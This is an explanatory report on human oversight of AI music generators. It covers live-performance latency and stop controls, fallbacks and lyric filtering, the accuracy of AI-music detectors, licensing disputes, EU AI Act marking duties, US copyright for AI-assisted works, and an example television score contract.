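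Twelve experienced musicians played with the new model and two earlier ones without knowing which was which. They rated the new model significantly higher than the older reward-trained model for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. One said of the older model that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". The new model was also trained on three song collections and the older one on only one, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of the bonus. Chord variety did increase, though, in simulations that changed only the bonus.

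This variety is still limited. The second network was trained on pop and folk songs as its examples of real music, so it might classify a convincing jazz progression as artificial. A musician who wants to widen the model's style would need to change the songs selected for training.

### Personal models

If pooled scores favour the majority, one solution is to give each musician her own preference model. Wu, Brade and colleagues list personalised preference models as future work, and Justus's program already gives every user a separate one. A musician who likes rough mixes would then train a model that makes them, without other users' scores overriding hers.

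A musician training a reward model on her own choices would need a lot of data. One person would need more than 3,300 hours to listen once to every pair in the MusicRL collection, and the reward model trained on those choices was only 60% accurate. Her choices should be more consistent than a crowd's, so she would need fewer, but probably still more than she would want to make. She could supply her own recordings instead of ratings, but De Berardinis and colleagues warn that a model trained on a small or uniform repertoire may copy existing pieces instead of writing new ones in the same style.

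A compromise would be to keep the shared reward model and correct it for each person. Kim and colleagues did something similar for new music systems, whose clips TuneJury tended to score too high or too low. They added one correction per system, and with ten rated pairs this matched a reward model retrained from scratch on 250. A musician could rate ten pairs in a few minutes. But one number can only correct a general bias, such as scoring polished clips too high, and a musician's taste may depend on the song. She might want a rough mix for the demo and a polished one for the single.

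## Monitoring and stopping a system while it runs

Training affects what a system tends to produce, but someone still has to deal with what it plays in a particular performance. This is the operating half of on-the-loop oversight, and it depends on a sequence in which the system generates music, a person or detector observes it, something in the music crosses a threshold, and a person or other software intervenes.

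Suppose a music system in a hotel lobby generates a song with a threat in the lyrics. Software transcribes the words, a classifier scores them above the permitted limit, and the player fades out the music and alerts the night manager. If the software checks the lyrics only once a minute, guests may hear the whole verse first. If the manager has left her phone in the office, she misses the alert and the music stays off until morning.

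The time available to monitor and stop a system varies a lot. On stage, the audience hears the music almost as soon as the system generates it. A system playing in a lobby can generate music several minutes ahead, and a streaming platform can hold a track for days before releasing it.

### Playing alongside a live system

A live music agent listens to musicians, responds in real time and makes some musical decisions of its own. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) analysed 184 of these systems, 153 from research papers and 31 from online videos. A backing track doesn't count as an agent because it neither varies nor learns.

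Under an older definition, an agent must at least be able to run "independently of composer intervention during performance". Oversight during the concert therefore falls to the performers, or perhaps to a sound engineer.

Early research concentrated on score followers, which track a human performance against a written score, for example to play the piano part under a violinist. The violinist knows which note should come next, so she hears a mistake at once. Later agents, such as George Lewis's Voyager, are harder to monitor because they contribute material of their own. There is no correct next note, so the performer has to decide whether an odd chord is a mistake or a musical choice. Kim and colleagues expect agents to develop from accompanists that react into partners that take the initiative, which would make such decisions more common.

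### Responding a bar late

Modrzejewski and colleagues separate two timing requirements that a live system has to meet. Throughput is sufficient if the system generates music at least as fast as the music plays. Response delay is the time a musician waits to hear the effect of something she does. A system that generates a minute of music in ten seconds has plenty of throughput, but if it always works in one-minute blocks, it responds too slowly for a duet.

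At 120 beats a minute, a bar of 4/4 lasts two seconds. Suppose a system generates music in two-second chunks that line up with the bars, and a guitarist playing with it changes key just after bar 5 begins. The system has already generated bar 5 in the old key, so it follows her in bar 6, almost a full bar late.

This assumes that generation takes no time. If each chunk takes a second to compute, the system has to start on bar 6 halfway through bar 5, and anything she plays after that point can only affect bar 7. For changes that come at random moments:

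longest delay = chunk length + computation time

average delay = half the chunk length + computation time

Here the longest delay is three seconds, or a bar and a half, and the average is two seconds. With half-second chunks that each take a quarter of a second to compute, the longest delay would be 0.75 seconds, or a beat and a half.

Shorter chunks can make the music less coherent. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a study in simulated streaming that varied the chunk length and how much of the musician's upcoming input the model received. It found a trade-off between perceived delay and musical coherence.

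Recent models have reduced the problem. Live Music Diffusion Models, from 2026, generate music block by block on consumer hardware and accept new text instructions as they play. LiveBand, also from 2026, accompanies a musician from her live audio by predicting about 93 milliseconds ahead. That is shorter than a sixteenth note at 120 beats a minute, which lasts 125 milliseconds, so a sudden change of key should cause only a brief clash. Researchers measure these delays on different hardware and with different procedures, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

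Software between the model and the loudspeakers can mute the output immediately, without waiting for the model's next chunk. The performer still needs time to notice the problem and reach for the button. If that takes a second and a half, the audience hears three beats of music at 120 beats per minute before the sound stops.

The mute also has to work when the rest of the system fails. *A Laptop Ensemble Performance System using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Proctor, 2020) describes a group whose laptops each ran a neural network in a web browser. While a network composed its next 16 bars, the sound and the controls froze for a few seconds. At the first of two concerts, the Wi-Fi dropped out. The neural networks kept generating without the shared clock, the laptops lost synchronisation, and the confused performers ended the piece after about two minutes.

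The second concert used an improved version and lasted the planned four minutes, though one performer had a note stick towards the end. Current systems may not freeze in this way, but a stop button that sends its command over Wi-Fi would still fail if the connection dropped, while a physical switch on the audio output would still work.

### The guitarist in CrowdForge

A performer can also lose control because somebody else has it. Hopkins, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdForge*, tested a system that let the audience direct the music at two small concerts. A set worked as follows:

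1. Audience members voted on their phones before the music began. Depending on the set, they chose musical settings, visual settings or both. The musical options included genre, tempo, instruments and the sound of the human guitarist's own instrument.
2. Software combined the votes, and an AI model generated clips to match.
3. About ten seconds later, a DJ began selecting and playing the clips.
4. The guitarist improvised over them for about seven minutes.

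The guitarist reported having "almost none" of the agency. Some audience members chose extreme or clashing settings to see how much influence they had, and the guitarist noticed a "push towards chaos". The DJ spent much of the time managing the system's output to keep the music viable, and felt limited in how far a song could build.

The DJ monitored the whole set and was also in the loop for each clip, because the DJ could choose not to play it. The guitarist could only react. The audience could make only one decision per set, which covered 210 bars (seven minutes at 120 beats a minute). One audience member wanted to adjust the settings live, and others couldn't hear what their more detailed choices had changed.

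In the questionnaire, the guitarist's tone was the only musical setting that gave the audience a sense of agency clearly above neutral. The audience therefore felt most in control when they were controlling a person, which may partly explain why the guitarist felt so little control. A foot switch that restored the guitarist's own tone would have been a modest but useful stop control.

Both musicians also found the concerts rewarding. The guitarist had to combine styles such as delicate acoustic textures and heavy metal distortion, and enjoyed the moments when they came together. This evidence comes from the written reflections of two people, and the audiences totalled 19. The study also had no set in which the audience directed musicians without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the generated music from the effect of the voting.

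### Stopping background music

Guests in a hotel lobby don't expect the music to respond to them, so the system can generate each song well in advance, check it, and play only what passes. Even a system that adapts to its surroundings could usually buffer 30 seconds of music, which is long enough for software to check a line of lyrics before a guest hears it.

De Berardinis and colleagues propose a stop control that would halt music promoting violence, hate speech or discrimination. For systems that have to keep playing, they suggest fallbacks besides muting the output and alerting an operator. The system could switch to an approved playlist or to a simpler method of generation, such as fixed musical rules. An interactive system could also prompt its user for guidance.

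They would trigger a fallback when listeners consider the music harmful or when it crosses a set threshold, for example for complexity, abrupt changes, hateful lyrics or similarity to an existing work. They leave the pairing of triggers and fallbacks to the designers of each system, and they have not tested any of them in use. One sensible pairing would be:

| Trigger | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
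| Threats or hate speech in the lyrics | Mute, alert the operator, then play the approved playlist | The next line may be worse |
| Close match to an existing song | Approved playlist, with the track kept for review | Someone has to compare the two songs |
| Abrupt or overly complex music | Simpler musical rules | The notes are the problem, and rules can limit them |
| Several complaints from listeners | Approved playlist and an alert | The detectors may have missed something |
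| Failed detector or lost connection | Playlist stored on site | Nothing is checking the new music |

Silence isn't always the safest response. It does no harm in a lobby, but a listener who uses generated music to regulate their mood or fall asleep may find a sudden stop more disturbing than a dull tune. Listeners in the PopMelodyGen study gave its rule-based program the lowest rating, but such a program could still serve as a fallback, which only has to be tolerable until someone fixes the problem.

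The threshold also determines how often the system alerts the operator. A detector that checks the music every 30 seconds makes 2,880 checks a day. If 1% of them produce false alarms, the night manager gets about 29 a day and will probably soon switch the alerts off. At 0.01%, she gets one false alarm every three or four days.

Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but the detector will then miss more real problems. It makes sense to use two thresholds, a low one for switching to a playlist, which causes little disruption, and a higher one for waking the manager. Once the playlist is on, it should keep playing until a person has checked what happened. Otherwise the system may return to the generator, cross the threshold again and alternate between the two all night.

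### Filtering lyrics without censoring songs

Lyrics are the hardest trigger to define. A filter that looks for banned words will stop a song that quotes a racist insult to condemn it, but will pass one that encourages violence in polite language. Such a filter is likely to block songs most often in genres that use a lot of provocative language, such as punk and drill, even when the songs are social commentary.

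De Berardinis and colleagues argue that provocative lyrics should be treated differently when an AI writes them, because it lacks a human songwriter's understanding of context and intent. To avoid censoring artistic expression, they propose that users set their own content preferences and thresholds, possibly with age limits, and that developers design the filters with a diverse group of artists and cultural experts. They also note that threats and hate speech may be illegal in some countries.

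Their distinction works well for an unattended system, where no person has chosen the words, but less well when a rapper writes a furious verse about the police and has a system perform it. The intent is hers even though the voice is artificial, and a filter that checks only the words can't distinguish her verse from one the model generated. Even if the model wrote the verse, she may have kept it because it expresses what she means.

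User-set thresholds solve part of this problem. The rapper can turn the filter down in her studio, and the hotel can turn it up in the lobby, where guests haven't chosen the music and children may be listening. But someone who wants songs that incite hatred will also turn the filter down. A system therefore needs some limits that users can't change, and these should be narrow, because an artist can't override them when they block a song by mistake.

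The filter should also show her which line it flagged and let her ask a person to review it. Replacing the line without telling her would be worse than refusing the song, since she might not notice until after its release. It is unclear how often current filters make either kind of mistake.

### Monitoring millions of songs

A platform has more time than a performer but much more music to monitor. In *Seven Million Songs a Day*, the blogger rawveg puts Suno's output at roughly 7 million songs a day. At three minutes each, that is 350,000 hours of music, and hearing it all would take almost 44,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The figure is second-hand, but even a tenth of that output would be far too much to review by ear.

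Streaming services receive only some of this music. The French service Deezer was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to rawveg, and nearly 90,000 in October 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In July 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that AI tracks had exceeded half of Deezer's daily uploads for the first time.

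AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload songs and play them automatically to collect royalties. A reviewer who listened to such a song might find nothing wrong with it, because the evidence of fraud is in the pattern of plays.

Deezer's counts come from its own detector, and Wendel gives no error rate for it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) makes a comparison that relies on this detector. In the survey, 74% of people who use streaming services thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track.

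The two figures describe different groups, and the second is very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a listener has 500 tracks, all made by humans, and a detector wrongly flags one human track in 1,000. The chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Deezer's detector may be much more accurate than that, but without an error rate nobody can tell how much of the 57% comes from false alarms.

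### What listeners can and can't hear

Listeners are poor at detecting AI-generated music. Wendel reports that 97% of the 9,000 people in a 2025 survey failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, 12.5% of people would have passed by guessing, so a pass rate of 3% would suggest that at least one of the songs misled people.

In a controlled experiment reported in *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played 308 listeners pairs of songs. Each pair had one human song and one AI song that a Suno user had posted on Reddit. Listeners could choose either song as the AI one, or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell".

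Participants chose a single song in only 57% of their answers, and 60% of those choices were right, so only about a third of all their answers were correct. When they did choose one song, they were right 66% of the time with similar pairs and 53% with randomly matched pairs, which was no better than guessing. People with more than ten years of playing experience did better, as did people who already knew about AI music services.

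Similar pairs may be easier to judge because the listener can compare two similar songs directly, whereas someone with a playlist hears one song at a time. The AI songs in the experiment dated from February 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to recognise.

Copying is even harder to hear, because a listener can recognise a copied melody only if she knows the original. Listening to all 20,000 hours of MusicGen's training music would take almost seven years at eight hours a day. Even if she recognises a tune, she can't tell by ear whether the model reproduced a recording or independently generated a phrase that thousands of songs share.

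A recording may carry no audible sign of its origin, so many detectors look for faint traces of the generation process instead (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, 2026). Most generators expand a compressed representation of the music into full sound, which adds small peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. The software finds these peaks by averaging the recording's spectrum over time, subtracting the smooth background, and comparing what remains with the pattern of a known generator.

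The positions of the peaks depend on the network's design, not its training data, so they can show that a generator made a recording but not whose songs the generator was trained on. To look for copying, other software has to compare the track with a catalogue of existing music. Modrzejewski and colleagues treat memorisation, attribution and the detection of AI music as separate questions, each with its own methods, and a track can pass one of these checks and fail another.

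### How accurate detectors are

Detectors of AI-generated music are very accurate on the kinds of music they were trained on. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on human music and the output of ten generators. The five best had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on AI and human tracks) of 99.5–99.8%.

The same researchers then tested detectors on 8,672 human tracks from an unfamiliar collection, all uploaded before 2010, years before the current generators existed. The best detector recognised 94.4% as human, and the next two recognised 79.8% and 75.8%. The rest, which were most of the detectors, recognised less than 60%, so they wrongly flagged more than two in five tracks as AI-generated. The best detector, which Deezer's researchers developed, also missed many tracks from some unfamiliar generators, so it may just be less likely to flag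 any track.

Detectors can also miss AI tracks made by new generators. In *IncrementDET*, Du, Li and He (2026) tested detectors on generators they had never encountered, with the detectors set to wrongly flag 5% of human tracks. The older detector caught at most 27.4% of the AI tracks and the new one caught 57.2%. After training on 25 tracks from the new generator, the new detector caught 93.2%.

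It learns quickly because it adds a small separate classifier for each generator and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. But each classifier is another chance to flag a human track by mistake. If 12 independent classifiers each wrongly flagged 5% of human tracks, together they would flag 46%. To keep the total at 5%, Du and colleagues set a stricter limit for each:

limit per classifier = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/12) ≈ 0.43%

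All of their tracks were instrumental, so the results may not carry over to songs with vocals.

Background music is much harder to check once it leaves the system. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, tested detectors on 40 hours of real television, where people often talk over the music. On clean tracks, the detectors had an F1 score of 0.992, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. On television, the score fell to 0.186 for a detector trained on clean music and 0.472 for one trained on music mixed with speech.

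The recordings were low quality, which made the test harder, but the researchers included only AI tracks that five detectors had all recognised in clean form, which should have made it easier. A hotel would therefore do better to check the signal before it reaches the loudspeakers than to put a microphone in the lobby.

Songs that mix human and AI parts are also hard to label accurately. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) describes a system for detecting generated vocals or accompaniment within a song, and reports modest performance with many false positives. A songwriter who sings her own melody over a generated band might reasonably want the label to show which parts are hers, but current detectors can't reliably tell them apart.

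### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are harmful, perhaps because they contain threats or copy another song. A detector catches 90% of the harmful tracks and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alarms: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- Total flags: 90 + 495 = 585
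- Share of flags that are correct: 90/585 ≈ 15%

False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 times as many harmless tracks as harmful ones. A much larger share of the same detector's flags would be correct if half of the tracks were targets. That is the case on Deezer's peak days if any AI-generated track counts as a target. The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of the targets in each case.

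| Share of tracks that are targets | False-alarm rate | Total flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 140 | 65% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,750 | 95% |

In the last row, 95% of the flags are correct, but the detector still flags one human track in 20, so it wrongly flags 250 of a day's 10,000 uploads. If the errors were independent, a musician with a 12-song album would have a 46% chance of having at least one song wrongly flagged.

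If the platform automatically removed every track the detector flagged in the original example, it would remove 495 harmless tracks to stop 90 harmful ones. But the detector could be very useful to human reviewers. At three minutes a track, listening to all 10,000 would take 500 hours, while the 585 flagged tracks would take just over 29. The ten harmful tracks the detector missed would still get through, and reviewers who hear mostly false alarms may become less careful.

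Review works best when reviewers can answer the question by listening. They can usually tell whether a lyric contains a threat, and they can compare two melodies if the software shows them the song it matched. They can't determine by ear whether a singer is real, because they are less reliable at this than the detector they are checking. They need other evidence, such as the musician's early demos, separate vocal takes or project files.

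An accused musician needs a way to supply that evidence. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* calls for recourse, especially where a mistake could cost artists money, and Dugelay and colleagues want detectors to be interpretable for the same reason. If the software shows which spectral peaks led to the flag, the musician's engineer can at least look for another explanation, which would not be possible with only a score of 0.97.

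## Deciding whether, when and how a system is used

A detector can show that a recording is probably AI-generated, but someone still has to decide whether to release it, broadcast it or pay for it. These are powers of command, and in the music business several people and companies share them. A singer can refuse to let a company clone her voice but has no say over the company's drum sounds. A streaming service can't stop anyone from generating a song, though it can refuse to carry it.

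| Power | Example | What makes it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A composer keeps generated music out of her score | A contract clause, or enough other work to turn the job down |
| Limit | A producer allows generated demos but no generated vocals | A written list of permitted uses |
| Require consent | A company must ask a singer before cloning her voice | A legal right over her voice, or a contract |
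| Approve release | A label manager holds back a finished track | Control of the recording or of the account that uploads it |
| Override | A music supervisor replaces a generated passage | Editable files and time to use them |
| Withdraw | A publisher ends a licence to train on its songs | A termination clause and a way to remove what is already in use |

Withdrawal is often the hardest of these to make effective. If a songwriter ends a company's licence to train on her songs, the company can leave them out of its next model, but the current model has already learned from them. Removing their influence would normally require retraining it. She is better protected if the company has to ask her before training on her songs.

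### Artists, labels and unions

Under an opt-in licence, a company may use music only from people who have agreed, while an opt-out licence lets it use everyone's music except that of people who object. If a label writes to 1,000 artists and 300 never reply, the company may use those 300 artists' music only under the opt-out licence.

Warner Music chose an opt-in arrangement when it settled its lawsuit against Suno in November 2025 and became Suno's licensing partner. Warner announced that artists and songwriters would control whether and how new AI-generated music used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. An artist may still have no veto over recordings she has signed over to a label, because the label can license those itself.

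Universal and Sony have gone to court instead. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the two companies' labels filed a new complaint on 18 September 2026, listing 60,202 recordings. The judge in the first case had said that these belonged in a parallel suit. The claims are still allegations, but US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so the theoretical maximum is about $9 billion if every recording counts separately. A court is very unlikely to award that much, but the possibility gives the labels a bargaining position that no individual songwriter has.

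Jason Isbell and several other musicians have also filed a proposed class action against Suno in Massachusetts, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. They accuse the company of exploiting attributes that identify them. A label's copyright in a recording doesn't cover the singer's identity, so artists can't rely on the labels' suits to settle this claim.

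A few laws directly protect a person's voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a right over the use of their voice, including simulations of it. In the EU, anyone who clones a real person's voice must comply with any national law that protects it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that labelling an unlawful clone doesn't make it lawful.

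Unions can strengthen individual consent by negotiating its terms for everyone. In July 2025, members of SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, approved an agreement with video game companies that requires consent for digital replicas of performers. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so that a company can't keep generating lines in striking performers' voices. The agreement covers performers in games, not composers, but a session singer whose employer has a model of her voice could benefit from similar protection.

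### What platforms admit and release

A platform can set conditions for accepting music, even though it can't control how people make it. In January 2026, the online music store Bandcamp banned music generated wholly or in substantial part by AI. The word "substantial" makes some cases hard to decide, such as a songwriter who sings her own melody over AI-generated accompaniment. Detectors are unreliable for such hybrids, so a fair decision would probably require asking her how she made the song.

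TechRadar's *'Great music is made by people'* reported in August 2026 that Suno is introducing download limits, watermarking and fingerprinting to stop people flooding streaming services. A download limit doesn't have to restrict experimentation. If the limit were 50 songs a month, a songwriter could still listen to hundreds of candidates and keep her favourites, while a fraudster with thousands of tracks to upload would need many accounts. But Suno sets the limit and can presumably raise it at any time, so musicians who want fewer generated songs on streaming services can't enforce it.

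### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight that doesn't cover ordinary music generators. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, including amendments up to July 2026. The people who oversee a system must be able to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it "in any particular situation", override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. These requirements combine the monitoring part of on-the-loop oversight with several powers of command.

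All of this applies only to high-risk systems, which are either part of products that EU safety law already regulates or stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services as examples of these fields. Writing songs is not a high-risk use, so a songwriter can't rely on Article 14 to demand a stop button or a way to reverse an edit. Even for high-risk systems, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the oversight rules until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products.

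A music system could still become high-risk because of another function. The hotel's lobby system, for example, might use cameras to infer guests' moods from their faces and generate calmer music when they look anxious. The Commission classes such emotion recognition as high-risk where the Act doesn't prohibit it. The hotel would already have to inform its guests, and Article 14 would apply to new systems of this kind from December 2027.

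### Marking and disclosing generated music

Article 50(2) requires the provider of a music generator, usually the company that develops it and offers it under its own name, to add marks to its output that software can read and to make a means of detecting them available. The Commission's guidelines specifically mention songs and instrumental music, and the duty also covers songs that mix human and generated parts. It doesn't cover noise reduction and other standard editing, or software that only arranges existing songs into a playlist.

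The guidelines are less clear about symbolic systems, because they cover audio, images, video and text but don't mention notes as data. A program that renders its notes as sound clearly produces audio, while one that exports only a MIDI file may fall outside the rule. Music performed live, which the audience hears immediately and nobody records, may be exempt if marking isn't technically feasible and the audience knows that AI is generating it.

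The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* points out that providers had little time to prepare, since the Commission published its final guidelines less than a fortnight before the first date. Providers can follow a voluntary code, which the Commission announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Those who don't sign it must justify their own measures to the authorities, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. The same analysis reports that no single technique currently meets the Act's standard, so a provider might combine a watermark in the sound with information attached to the file. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business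 federation.

Deployers, who use a system professionally and take responsibility for that decision, have a separate duty to tell the audience about deep fakes. A deep fake is generated or altered content that resembles real people or events and could falsely seem authentic. The Commission's examples include generated music that resembles an existing artist's individual style. Because this is evidently artistic work, the deployer may disclose its origin in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment.

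The Act's closest term for a person in command is "deployer", because the role depends on deciding whether and how to use a system, not on operating it. The Commission adds that a company that orders an advertisement from an agency, without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. The same reasoning probably applies to a broadcaster that commissions a score. This may discourage broadcasters from setting careful rules for a composer's use of AI, since doing so could give them duties they would otherwise avoid.

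The Act also contains a detailed sign-off rule, but only for text. A publisher doesn't have to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a competent person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Under the Commission's guidelines, the reviewer must examine the substance, and a quick approval or spelling check isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. Generated music has no equivalent exemption, so any duty to mark or disclose a song remains even if a label manager has reviewed all of it and approved it.

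| Duty under the Act | Who has it | Does it cover generated music? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Not normally | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking and detection | Provider | Yes, for audio | Yes |
| Disclosure of deep fakes | Deployer | Yes, if it could pass for a real artist or event | Yes |
| Labelling of public-interest text | Deployer | No | Yes |

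The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Copyright and human control

Human control also matters in US copyright law, but for deciding who wrote the work rather than who supervised the system. The US Copyright Office published its position in January 2025, and Publishers Weekly's *New Government Report Addresses Copyrightability of AI Works* summarises the main conclusions. Copyright doesn't protect purely AI-generated material, or material where a person had too little control over the expression. With current technology, prompts alone don't give enough control. People can still hold copyright in their own work where it remains perceptible in the output, in their creative selection or arrangement of generated material, and in their creative changes to that material.

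The US Copyright Office illustrated the problem with prompts using a generated picture of a cat. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the prompt had left out the cat's breed, pose and expression, and that the picture contained an incongruous human hand. A description of a song, such as "a sad piano ballad about leaving home", leaves even more open because it doesn't specify a single note. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes a difference.

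For a songwriter, these conclusions would probably work out as follows:

| What she does | What copyright would probably protect |
|---|---|
| Types a description and keeps the first song | Nothing in the generated song |
| Rewrites the description 50 times and keeps the best song | Still nothing in the generated song |
| Supplies her own melody, which listeners can still hear | Her melody |
| Chooses and orders generated passages creatively | The selection and arrangement, but not the passages |
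| Rewrites the generated bass line | Her changes, if they are creative enough |
| Uses AI to enhance her own recording | Her recording, as before |

Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* describes the Office's view that assistive tools leave existing protection in place as long as the system doesn't make the expressive choices. The last row follows from that view. The third row gives control adherence some legal importance, because if a system follows only half of her melody, less of her own work remains perceptible in the result.

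Courts have so far dealt only with the simplest case, in which a system makes a work on its own. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture made this way by his "Creativity Machine". In 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Declining an appeal sets no national precedent, so the law firm analysis Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in arguing that this essentially applies the appeals court's rule nationwide. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still consider the question in a later case.

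Thaler had named the machine as the author and given up the argument that he was the author himself, so his case doesn't show how much human control is enough. Jason Allen's case is a better test. He used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains that Allen compares the software to a camera, since photographers can be authors even though a machine records the image. The comparison is partly persuasive, but a photographer can usually see what is in front of the lens before taking the picture, while Allen had to wait for each result.

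In January 2026, the government rejected his argument in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the government holds that refining or curating generated work isn't enough unless the applicant limits the claim to their own original contributions. The case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

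Whatever the court decides, authorship and oversight will remain separate. A songwriter who rejects 600 candidates has been in the loop for every one, but in the Copyright Office's view she may hold no copyright in the song she keeps. Another songwriter might license her melody to a company whose staff use it to condition a model. She could hold copyright in the melody wherever it remains perceptible in the output, even if she never heard any of the candidates and had no power to stop them.

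A service's terms can't give users copyright in a song that has no human author. In Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don't Grant Copyright* (2026), Hunter Hillman, head of product at Daydream, notes that Suno assigns its rights in the output to paying subscribers but doesn't promise that any copyright exists. He reports that Suno also stopped telling subscribers that they "owned" their songs after the Warner settlement. He concludes that Suno remains the author, but this is hard to reconcile with the rule that an author must be human. If nobody contributed enough to be the author, Suno has no copyright to assign. His more practical objection is that typing one prompt and receiving a finished file leaves a songwriter without the record of creative choices needed to support a claim.

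### A commission for a television score

Suppose a European broadcaster commissions a composer to score a six-part drama with 20 cues (separate pieces of music) in each episode, or 120 in all. She wants to use a generative system for some of the background textures. The producer also wants a digital copy of the singer who performs the title song. Their contract could set these rules:

| Use | Rule | Who approves | What the composer records |
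|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches based on her own themes | Allowed | The composer | Her usual project files |
| Generated textures under her own music | Allowed with one named, licensed system | The music supervisor, for each cue | The system's version, her inputs and her edits |
| A copy of the singer's voice | Allowed for wordless lines in two episodes | The singer, then the producer | Signed consent stating the lines, episodes and fee |
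| A wholly generated cue | Not allowed | Nobody | Nothing |
| An imitation of a named artist | Not allowed | Nobody | Nothing |

The ban on wholly generated cues is partly commercial. The broadcaster is paying for a score it can own and sell abroad, and a cue without a human author might have no US copyright. Chris Castle writes in Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026) that film and television licensing relies on a chain of title, a record of who wrote, owned and sold each piece of music, and that a gap in this record can make a production harder to insure.

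The music supervisor's approval should meet the Commission's standard for reviewing text, even though the law doesn't require this for music. She would listen to the whole cue against the picture and read the record of how the composer made it. If the composer later used the system to change the cue, she would have to approve the new version. A change of volume in the final mix wouldn't need another approval.

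The records would also help with legal duties. The Commission's guidelines don't require marks on material that stays within a film production, so the rejected sketches need none, but the final output does. The broadcaster should check that those marks survive mixing. The broadcaster would probably be a deployer of the cloned voice, since it decided to use the clone and set the conditions. If viewers could mistake the clone for a real performance, the broadcaster must tell them by the time they first hear it, so a notice in the opening titles would be safer than one in the closing credits.

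The contract also needs to state what would end each use:

- If the singer withdraws her consent, the producer removes her cloned voice from every episode that isn't finished. Episodes already broadcast stay as they are, because the contract told her so before she signed.
- If the service changes its model or its terms, the composer stops using it until the supervisor has approved the new version.
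- If a texture closely matches an existing recording, the broadcaster takes the episode offline until the composer has replaced it.
- If a court finds that the service trained its model unlawfully, the composer stops using it and the broadcaster's lawyers review every cue that contains its output.

Suppose 12 of the 120 cues contain generated textures when such a ruling arrives. With proper records, the lawyers can identify those 12 immediately and leave the other 108 alone. If the composer also kept each texture on a separate track, she can mute it and deliver the rest of the cue the same day. If she kept only the finished mixes, she would have to remake all 12.

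### When a musician can't afford to refuse

This contract is based on the assumption that the composer could have said no. But if the broadcaster offers half the usual fee because AI will "save time", and three other composers would accept, she may agree because she has to pay her rent. Her signature then doesn't show that she had much choice. The singer may be in the same position if the producer won't hire her for the title song unless she also consents to the clone.

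The broadcaster can also lack command without knowing it. Castle writes that people who offer AI tracks to music supervisors mostly don't disclose that the tracks are AI-generated, and often use aliases or profiles of artists who don't exist. He is arguing against the AI companies and gives no figures, but even occasional concealment would make a ban on generated music hard to enforce. Users of a known service may still not know what its model was trained on. According to Castle, Udio admitted taking audio from YouTube for training only in its answer to a lawsuit from Sony. A composer who wanted to avoid models trained that way couldn't have learned this from the interface.

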